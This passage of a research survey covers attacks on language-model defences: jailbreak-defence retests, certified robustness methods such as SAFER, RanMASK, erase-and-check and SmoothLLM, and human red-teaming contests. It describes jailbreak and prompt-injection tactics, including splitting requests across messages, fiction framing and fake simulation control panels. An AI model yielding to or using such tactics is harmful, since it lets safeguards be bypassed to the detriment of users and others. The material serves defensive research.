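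Schwinn and colleagues feared that the field was "treading water" and recommended smaller problems with measurable answers, such as making a model reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold. The success of *Claudini*'s random-token task has since partly supported this advice, at least for building attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues were less accurate in predicting that independent retests of language-model defences would be rare because the attacks take so much computation and effort. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published twelve retests. But their team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the computation and effort required may still deter smaller groups. The evidence on jailbreaks is also thinner than the total of twelve broken defences suggests, because only two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were jailbreak defences.

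Some researchers object that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a useful threat model should limit the attacker's computation and let the defender keep some parts secret, as Apple does with Face ID. GCG took 513,000 model evaluations in their set-up, so a defence that multiplied that number could be valuable. They added that an attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to comply.

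This objection is weak against most of the prompt-injection results. The evolutionary search never needed the model's weights, and when it succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. It did receive the guard classifiers' confidence scores, which a provider could withhold. The objection is stronger for the jailbreak retests. Derya and Sunar needed gradients from the protected model, and someone with that much access could remove the safety training instead. Their result shows that JBShield has a serious flaw, but not how often an outsider could exploit it in a closed service.

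A limit on the attacker's budget is reasonable if the test report states it. The two figures for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, show developers how resistance declines as the attacker's budget grows. A limit on the variety of attacks is harder to justify. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the best single setting of a jailbreak method missed requests that other settings of the same method could break. A developer who defends only against the setting in the published result will leave those weaknesses open.

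Another reply is that a weak filter still stops casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues accept that guard classifiers can block unsophisticated attacks, but in their tests some guards blocked few of them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the stock attack's success rate from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. A developer who wants a filter against casual misuse can choose one with a static test, provided the test also counts the ordinary requests that the filter blocks.

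Casual users can copy published jailbreaks. The template that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro on every request was a public post written for an earlier model. A filter that stops amateurs today may stop none of them once an expert publishes a way round it, unless the developer updates the filter quickly. How much this matters depends on the harm. Blocking most attempts to write abusive messages is worthwhile, but a single success may be too many if the answer would help someone build a biological weapon.

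Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but say the worst case has barely improved. The results for Gemini 4 Argon are consistent with this, since most attacks failed but a third still succeeded at full budget. "No progress" is too strong a description, though, because stock attacks and most contest entries no longer work on this model.

Defenders can also check a language model's answers for dangerous help, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Image classifiers did not offer this option because, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, they output only a label, which gives a detector almost nothing to check. When a chat model's answers are checked, an attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the request, and still be able to use the answer.

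## Mathematical guarantees against text attacks

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, for individual inputs, that no change within a stated perturbation set can alter the classifier's prediction. This lower bound, called certified accuracy, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof.

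Checking every altered text one by one is possible only for very short texts. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, each position has six options, counting the original word, so the sentence has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Checking a million versions a second would take about 116 years. Film reviews are longer, and in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB review had 10^31 versions under the allowed substitutions.

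Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much an ordinary attack can miss. They trained a small classifier of film-review sentences to resist HotFlip, then attacked it with HotFlip, allowing up to three typos per sentence. The classifier still labelled 74.9% of the sentences correctly. Each typo could only replace a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, so no sentence had more than about 1.4 million versions, and they could check them all. The classifier labelled every version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. In one case HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the label from negative to positive.

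### Boxes around word vectors

Jia et al. and Huang et al. both used interval bound propagation, a method from image research. It replaces the separate versions of a text with a range of numbers that covers them all.

1. For each word, collect its vector and the vectors of its allowed substitutes. Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed vector.
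2. For each unit in the network's first layer, work out the lowest and highest value it could take if the inputs lay anywhere in their boxes. Do the same for the next layer, using the ranges just found, and so on to the output.
3. Look at the worst end of the final range. If it still gives the right label, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

Take the two-word review "great film", and suppose an attacker may change "great" to "good" or "fine" and "film" to "movie". Give each word a vector of two numbers: "great" is (0.9, 0.2), "good" is (0.6, 0.4), "fine" is (0.5, 0.1), "film" is (0.1, 0.3) and "movie" is (0.2, 0.2). A toy network adds the two words' vectors to get (a, b), then computes

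h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

and calls the review positive if the score is above zero.

The box for the first word runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second, and the box for the second word runs from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. Adding the two boxes puts a between 0.6 and 1.1, and b between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5, and the highest possible h₂ is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, which proves that all six versions of the review stay positive.

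The true minimum is 0.7, for "good film". The bound is lower because the box combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "good", and no word has that vector. This gap can prevent a proof even when no attack exists. If the last step were h₁ − 10h₂, the six real scores would stay the same, but the bound would fall to −0.5 and the review would get no certificate.

The slack grows from layer to layer, so the method gives almost nothing on a network trained in the usual way. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for an ordinary convolutional network. They therefore trained the network to be easy to certify, by minimising

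(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ sets how much the bound counts. The network also learned to rearrange its word vectors so that each word and its substitutes fitted into a small box. Without this rearrangement, certified accuracy on the development reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

With it, the network reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on test reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues was 75.0%, so its robust accuracy lies between the two figures. Computing 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours on the same reviews. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

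Huang and colleagues limited the number of changes. A plain box can't express that limit because it allows every character to change at once. They replaced the first box with a tighter shape whose corners are the sentences with a single typo, each pushed outwards in proportion to the number of typos allowed. When they checked every version of each sentence, the resulting classifier was right under the worst three typos 73.1% of the time, against 25.8% for the one trained on HotFlip attacks. Accuracy on clean sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training. With synonyms instead of typos, the advantage was much smaller (76.5% against 74.6%). No sentence in that test had more than 5,136 versions, so an ordinary attack missed less.

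Both teams used shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers. BERT also splits different misspellings of a word into different numbers of pieces, so there are no fixed positions to bound.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed tighter bounds for transformers, the type of network used in BERT and today's chat models. The method bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of a separate range, which preserves some information about how units vary together. The networks in the paper had one to three layers, while the standard small BERT has twelve. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) still considered certified training of this kind unworkable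 for BERT.

### Votes over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If an attacker's edit barely changes which copies are likely to come up, it can change the share of copies given each label only slightly.

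Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this to synonyms. SAFER replaces every word with a random choice from a pool of up to 100 related words. If an attacker changes "great" to "good", the copies now come from the pool for "good", which shares most of its members with the pool for "great". Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap, as a fraction, between the pool for word i and the pool for any of its synonyms. However the attacker combines synonyms in a text of L words, the vote share of any label can move by at most

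Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

If the right label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q, it wins for every allowed version of the text. With two words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9, Q is 0.145, so the lead must exceed 0.29. A vote of 80% to 20% gives a lead of 0.6, which is easily enough. With 20 words that each overlap by 0.95, Q is 0.64 and the lead would have to exceed 1.28, which is impossible because a lead can't be more than 1. SAFER can still certify long reviews because of how it builds the pools. When a word's synonyms, their synonyms and so on total fewer than 100 words, every word in the chain gets the same pool. Each of these words then has an overlap of 1, so swapping it doesn't help the attacker.

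The proof needs only the classifier's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could use BERT, and they certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. An undefended BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by less than four points. On Amazon reviews, a smoothed convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%, though this was still higher than the 14.00% from interval bounds.

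Both clean and certified accuracy depend heavily on pool size. On IMDB with the convolutional network, pools of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on clean reviews but only 65.6% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 gave 88.1% clean and 81.2% certified, and pools of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. *Causal Intervention* reports that in one case SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, and attributes the drop to the chains, which link many words with unrelated meanings.

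SAFER's proof covers only word swaps from the defender's own synonym list, which required a similarity of at least 0.8, whereas TextFooler normally accepts 0.5. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker had a different list, so SAFER's much lower accuracy there doesn't contradict the proof. The listed synonyms may also change a text's meaning, which is the separate problem that human checks exposed.

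Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a list. Their method, RanMASK, hides most of the words in each copy and takes a vote. The attacker may change any d words to anything at all, including misspellings, provided the number of words stays the same. If a text has h words and each copy keeps k of them, the share of copies with at least one changed word is

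Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The original label is safe if its share of the vote exceeds 0.5 + βΔ. Here β is the fraction of the affected copies that would have voted for that label before the attack, since the attacker can take away only those votes.

If an attacker changes five words of a 40-word news item and each copy keeps four words, 43% of the copies contain a changed word. Even if the attacker controls the vote of every such copy (β = 1), the label is safe if it received more than 93% of the original vote. If each copy keeps 20 words, 98% contain a changed word, and no label can pass this strict version of the test. A useful guarantee therefore requires a classifier that can work from very little text.

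Classifiers can still identify the topic of a news item when most of its words are hidden. On AG News, a collection of short news items, *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden, and that more than half of the items could withstand a change to any one word. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell only to 91.1%, and more than half of the items could withstand changes to any five words. Hiding words can reduce accuracy more on film reviews. *CERT-ED* (2024) found that hiding 95% of the words cut accuracy on IMDB to 50%, which is no better than guessing at random between two labels. On one-sentence reviews, Zeng and colleagues could certify more than half of the texts against changes to only two words.

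The five-word figure also depends on an estimate of β. The true value varies with the words the attacker picks, which the defender doesn't know, so *MaskPure* follows RanMASK in approximating it by the label's overall share of the vote. An attacker could choose words for which the true β is higher than the estimate. Setting β to 1 avoids the estimate but certifies fewer texts.

Later work has extended the method to other changes and models. *CERT-ED* deletes words instead of masking them and covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It certified larger sets of changes than RanMASK on four of five datasets, with better clean accuracy. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) has the language model fill in the masked words itself before classifying the text, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

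### One code for many misspellings

Robust encodings guarantee resistance to typos without random copies. Pruthi and colleagues had found that a word recogniser protects a classifier better when it turns many misspellings into the same word. Jones and colleagues based their whole defence on this. They sorted 100,000 common words into clusters. They then replaced every word, and every typo of it, with the most frequent word in a cluster, so the classifier never receives the original spelling.

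The clusters have to keep a word's code the same when it is misspelled, while also keeping different words apart. An attacker can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If the two words are in different clusters, "aut" must go to one of them, so a typo can change the code for the other. Putting every pair that shares a typo into one cluster solves this, but it also merges words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about", because a chain of other words connects them. The better version therefore lets rare words such as "abet" have typos in more than one cluster so that common words can stay apart.

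The attacker in their tests could make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule, and one-sentence film reviews have an average of 10^97. But for 66% of those reviews, every version has the same encoding, and almost all the rest have few enough encodings to check one by one. Robust accuracy can therefore be computed exactly. Averaged over six language tasks, BERT with these encodings was right on 71.3% of texts under the worst typos. BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser scored 35.3% against an attack that tried only some of the possible typos, so its robust accuracy was probably lower still.

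Accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. It fell by about 11 points on film reviews and by more than 15 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of this loss seems to come from merging words that a reader would never confuse.

I doubt that Jones and colleagues' framework extends to synonyms as easily as they say. Jia and colleagues had considered giving all similar words one code and found that chains of neighbours would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Clusters that trade off the two aims could break up this class, but then some synonym swaps would change the code.

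| Method | Model and texts | Changes covered | Clean accuracy, before and after | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Shallow network, IMDB reviews | Any words, from a list of similar words | 89%, 81% | 74.2% |
| Interval bounds (Huang and colleagues) | Shallow network, one-sentence reviews | Up to three keyboard typos | 79.8%, 74.2% | 73.1% |
| SAFER | BERT, IMDB reviews | Any words, from a list of synonyms | 91%, at least 87.35% | 87.35% |
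| RanMASK | Pretrained language model, news items | Any five words | 96.2% with light masking, 91.1% | Over 50% |
| Robust encodings | BERT, six tasks | One typo in every word | 86.2%, 76.1% | 71.3% |

The rows cover different tasks and different changes, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. The table does show that certified text classification moved from toy networks to BERT within about a year. BERT has around 110 million parameters, a small fraction of a modern chat model's.

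### Guarantees for chat models

The chat-model versions mostly certify a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful, because that turns the problem back into classification.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the simplest of these defences. To guard against a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the method runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, for 21 checks in all. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker has added a suffix of 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. The attack therefore fails whatever the suffix, as long as the filter flags the original request on its own.

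If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the defence must try every combination of deletions. For up to three insertions in a prompt that ends up 30 tokens long, that takes

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 checks

Besides requiring more computation, extra checks block more harmless prompts, because a prompt has to pass every check. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts, and 4,526 checks would block practically all of them. The copies overlap heavily, so the errors won't be independent and the true figures should be lower. But the problem still gets worse with every token the guarantee has to cover.

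SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and has the chat model answer every copy. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label. The idea came from the fragility of GCG suffixes, which worked less than 1% of the time after 10% of their characters were randomly replaced.

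With 11 copies, a majority is six. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of being refused, the chance of a majority refusal is about 99%. If the chance per copy is 40%, it falls to about 25%. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so whether it helps depends on how the random changes affect the attack.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes an answer to that question. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed, and works otherwise. Given k, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the percentage of characters changed and the number of copies, they can calculate exactly how likely SmoothLLM is to stop the attack. But k depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. A role-play scenario may work just as well with a tenth of its letters wrong, since capable chat models can understand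 text with typos. This fits Robey and colleagues' own results, in which SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate below 1% on two open models, but only halved that of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The defence runs the model once per copy for every message, and it also makes the answers worse for ordinary users. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

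### How far the bounds reach

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets upper and lower bounds on the robustness of such defences. For the upper bound, Chen and colleagues built a stronger suffix search and ran it against the complete defended system, an adaptive attack like those that broke many other defences. Three open chat models refused in 0% to 2% of cases when protected by defences without randomness, including a perplexity filter and protective prompts. With SmoothLLM and two similar randomised defences, they refused in 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't believe the higher figures. The attacker had 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means, so they think the randomness mostly disrupted the search. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which tends to exaggerate an attack's success.

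For the lower bound, they certified a safety detector that scores prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The defence randomly masks or replaces tokens in many copies of a prompt, averages the detector's scores, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose it masks each token with probability m, and the average score for a harmful request is s. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are hidden with probability m^d, and such copies look the same as copies of the original. The average score after the attack is therefore at least

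s − (1 − m^d)

Chen and colleagues used m = 0.1 to certify changes anywhere in a prompt. Even if the detector gives every copy of a harmful request a score of 1, the bound is 0.01 after two replacements, 0.0001 after four and 0.00001 after five. They had to set the threshold at 0.000046 to certify anything useful, so a prompt counts as harmful if the detector flags more than about one in 22,000 of its altered copies.

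With this threshold, the best detector, built on GPT-4o, reached an average certified distance of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking on 50 short harmful requests. One built on Vicuna reached about 1. When Chen and colleagues recalculated some of their results with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average distance fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but did not measure its false-alarm rate on separate prompts. Applying it would also take a lot of computation. They used a million altered copies per request, and a filter that examined 100,000 copies of a borderline prompt would get only four or five flags on average.

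They tested suffixes separately, on a detector built on Llama 3. They appended padding to each prompt and allowed replacements anywhere except in the prompt's first ten tokens. The detector could withstand 6.41 replaced tokens on average, while GCG suffixes usually have 20 tokens. Neither result covers inserted or deleted tokens.

Better mathematics alone would not extend the two-token result very far. Chen and colleagues asked how few tokens someone would have to remove from a harmful request to make it harmless. If a request needs both a dangerous action and a target, removing two tokens can be enough. A correct detector should then stop flagging it, so the certified distance should be at most one. By their own annotation, the limit for these requests averaged 2.12 tokens, and the GPT-4o detector had almost reached it.

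When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times to lengthen the prompts, the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified distance rose only to about 7. Most of that gap arose because random changes hit important words as often as unimportant ones. Noise that spared the important words might do better, but they leave open how to prove anything about it.

### Rewritten requests

A proof about a perturbation set means little unless the set meets two conditions. It must contain the texts that attackers will send, and every text in it must deserve the same label as the original. For misspellings and good synonyms, a set of limited edits can come close to meeting both. For jailbreaks, a set defined by the number of edits meets neither. A role-play prompt may share no sentence with the plain request behind it, so it lies hundreds of edits away, while a harmless question may lie only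 two edits away. Any set large enough to include the role play also includes countless harmless prompts, and a filter that gave them all the same verdict would be useless.

A proof about meaning instead of edits would avoid this, but it would require a mathematical definition of which prompts are requests for the same dangerous help, and writing that definition is close to the problem the filter is supposed to solve.

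The certificate also covers only the harmful requests that the underlying filter already recognises. If the filter recognises 90% of unaltered harmful requests, erase-and-check guarantees that it will detect those same requests with a suffix attached, but it guarantees nothing about the other 10%. A filter's verdict can be provably stable and still be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the chat model will write in reply to prompts that pass the filter.

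Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify the chat model itself. One is to prove that its answer won't begin with "sure", the kind of opening that GCG tries to force. This would rule out only attacks that depend on such an opening. The other is to prove that a judge would call the answers safe. This is closer to what a developer wants, but it assumes the judge makes no mistakes, and they expect useful bounds to be hard to get in practice.

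### Where a guarantee still helps

Certificates work best when the attacker's options are already limited in practice. A scammer who must keep a message readable, or someone trying to get an abusive comment past a moderation filter, can't rewrite the text as freely as a jailbreaker can. An application may also accept outside text only in a short field of a fixed form, which greatly reduces the number of possible inputs. For automated suffixes of known maximum length, running a small filter 21 times may be practical, provided its false-alarm rate is very low.

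Text normalisation also gives a guarantee for models of any size. Once a program strips the zero-width characters from a prompt, an attacker provably gains nothing by adding them. This is the simplest form of robust encoding, and it needs no training, voting or bounds.

Researchers can also use exact checks to test their attacks, as Huang and colleagues did with HotFlip and Carlini and colleagues did with later text searches. To test a new jailbreak search, a team could build a small filter, choose a limited set of edits, find every successful attack by brute force, and count how many the search misses.

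## Contests between human attackers and models

People can write any attack they like and think of a new approach when the old ones stop working, while a search program can try only the kinds of edit its designer allowed. Some researchers have therefore paid people to write attacks, retrained the model on the results, and sent people back for another round, which approximates an arms race under controlled conditions.

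### Three rounds against a reading model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to fool models that predict whether a sentence follows from a passage. Each worker received a passage and a label ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and had to write a sentence that deserved the label but that the model would get wrong. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model gave each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Pay rose as the rounds got harder. Workers also earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, but only if other people confirmed its label. Two checkers had to agree with the writer, and a third settled any disagreement.

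The first target was BERT. For later rounds, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and trained it on sentences from earlier rounds. They made several copies and used a random one for each try, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
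| Model errors, before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model errors that checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The slight rise in round three probably comes from adding news, fiction and speech transcripts to the passages. The rate of confirmed errors on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds, fell further, to 6.9%. The number of tries is a weaker sign of progress because the limit on tries had doubled. Checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds, so attacks written by people need the same scrutiny as TextFooler's.

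Retraining explains only part of the fall after round one. RoBERTa scored 54.0% on the first round's test questions before it had trained on any of the workers' sentences, and 68.7% afterwards. The improvement did not carry over to the second round, where the retrained model got only 19.3% of the questions right, when guessing would get 33%. A low score was expected, because workers wrote those questions to fool copies of the same model. But even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first round's questions, 48.9% on the second's and 44.4% on the third's, so the later attacks were also harder to defend against by retraining.

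Retraining reduced some weaknesses much more than others. Workers had heavily exploited weaknesses in reasoning about numbers in the first two rounds, and RoBERTa's score on a separate test of that skill rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its score on a test of negation hardly changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%.

### Twenty rounds with a comparison group

Data from such a contest may be specific to the model that people were trying to fool. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that workers will converge on the kinds of reasoning that the target model handles worst. Nie and colleagues' results show some sign of this. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat another model, XLNet, on ordinary test sets but did worse than XLNet on the questions that workers had written to fool RoBERTa.

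In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other domains.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that the benefits would appear only after more rounds, so they ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Three groups of workers wrote sentences about the same ten passages. One group had no model to fool, one faced a model that never changed, and one faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and other workers checked the labels. For the final test, experts wrote nearly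 1,000 questions about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, and by round 20 the model trained on sentences from the third group made 26% fewer errors. The best such model scored 84.4%, well below the 93.2% people scored. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but they were more varied, and their wording alone revealed the answer less often.

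Wallace and colleagues then trained a different model, ALBERT, on each group's sentences. Its error rate was 16.9% with the ordinary sentences and 14.2% with those from the third group, a reduction of 16%, compared with 26% for the original model. The data therefore suited the original model best, but ALBERT still got most of the benefit. The benefit did not extend to other subjects, since all three versions scored about the same as the model they had started from on two test sets about other texts.

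A developer who retrains a chat model on successful jailbreaks can't limit users to ten passages. If jailbreak training works the same way, many rounds of it will make a model much harder to break on the subjects that attackers have covered but will help little on other subjects.

### Conversations that break jailbreak defences

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The testers could only chat with the model and choose how random its answers were. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 30 minutes per person for each request. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

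Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR, each of which had to fit the jailbreak into a single message.

| Defence | How it works | People | Any of six automated attacks | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts harmful outputs inside the model, as in Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | Trains against attacks on the model's internal activations | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
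| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | Commercial system with internal safeguards | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table gives attack success rates. Cygnet's automated figures come from its developers, who used a different set-up, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, but RR and LAT would have seemed nearly secure from automated tests alone. The ranking also changed with human attackers, who broke Cygnet more often than RR.

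Li and colleagues found that people could also recover dangerous knowledge of biology from a model after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to erase it. Human testers got correct answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for six automated attacks combined. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity, but they had 240 hours in all and no time limit on any one question.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours human attackers in some ways. These people could send many messages, and human testing cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks. But GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the model's weights, which the human attackers did not.

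Much of the human advantage seems to come from conversation. People succeeded in about 71% of cases across the four defences, and 92% of those successes took more than one message. Single messages therefore succeeded in only about 6% of cases, no better than the best automated attack on LAT. The 6% figure understates what people could do in one message, because they had no reason to perfect it when they could send another. Li and colleagues suggest a future experiment that limits people to a single message, which would show how much of the advantage comes from conversation.

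Li and colleagues released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. One common tactic was to split a harmful request across several messages that each looked harmless. Testers also framed requests as fiction or as emergencies, and hid harmful content among harmless questions.

A text classifier judges each text separately and returns only a label, so an attacker has no earlier conversation to build on and no refusal to argue with. Attackers also had to preserve the text's meaning, which limited them to small edits, and a program can try thousands of those while a person tries a few. A chat model takes the earlier conversation into account, and its developers have trained it to be helpful, so an attacker can establish a context and then ask for a little more each time. Refusals often include a reason, which a person can use to decide what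 to change. TextFooler's synonyms, GCG's suffixes and Best-of-N's scrambled letters don't build up a context or respond to the reasons for a refusal.

People also outdid automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest with 500 participants, where the attacks were prompt injections, so conversation can't be their only advantage.

### Large public competitions

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a laboratory can hire. In the HackAPrompt competition, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), participants had to make a model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key despite its instructions. They solved nine of the ten challenges within days. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest on an online platform run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents with simulated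 tools break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform. Participants planted instructions in emails, code or web pages, and in nearly all scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models |
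|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 | 43,295 (7.7%) | 3 |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 22 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | 13 |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. The table includes every prompt people tried in HackAPrompt's practice area. Of the prompts they chose to submit for scoring, 83.2% worked.

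Most of these attacks were not strictly jailbreaks. HackAPrompt deliberately avoided harmful content, and the last contest covered only prompt injection. The 2025 challenge came closest when participants talked directly to an agent to get prohibited content, such as scams or malicious code. They succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

In the 2025 challenge, people made every model commit every type of violation at least once. In the later contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios and on 0.5% of attempts, compared with 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how much progress this shows, because Opus faced only about 12,000 attempts, while models in the earlier challenge faced about 80,000 each on average. Successes on each model also kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

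More recent results still vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. Contests like this can't show how much retraining helped, because the models, tasks and participants change from one contest to the next. Wallace and colleagues could measure the effect of retraining because they kept the passages fixed and had comparison groups.

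### When one winning attack works on several models

Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful prompts on six models and found that many worked on more than one, though not consistently. Prompts that had beaten ChatGPT in the competition did poorly when rerun on it, but OpenAI had updated the model by then. In the 2025 challenge, a single template with a slot for the harmful task worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

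In the most thorough test, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of this difference arises because most other models are easier to break than Opus, but it also appears when the target is always Opus. Attacks that had beaten Sonnet worked on Opus more than 10% of the time, while those that had beaten GPT-5 worked 5% of the time or less. An attack that beats a resistant model is therefore more likely to work on other models. The exact rates are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample and participants could refine an attack on one model before trying it on the next.

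The most widely useful template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful attacks based on it came from one participant. If that person hadn't entered, the organisers might never have learned of the weakness, and they can't know what people who didn't enter would have found.

### How prizes and rules shape the attacks

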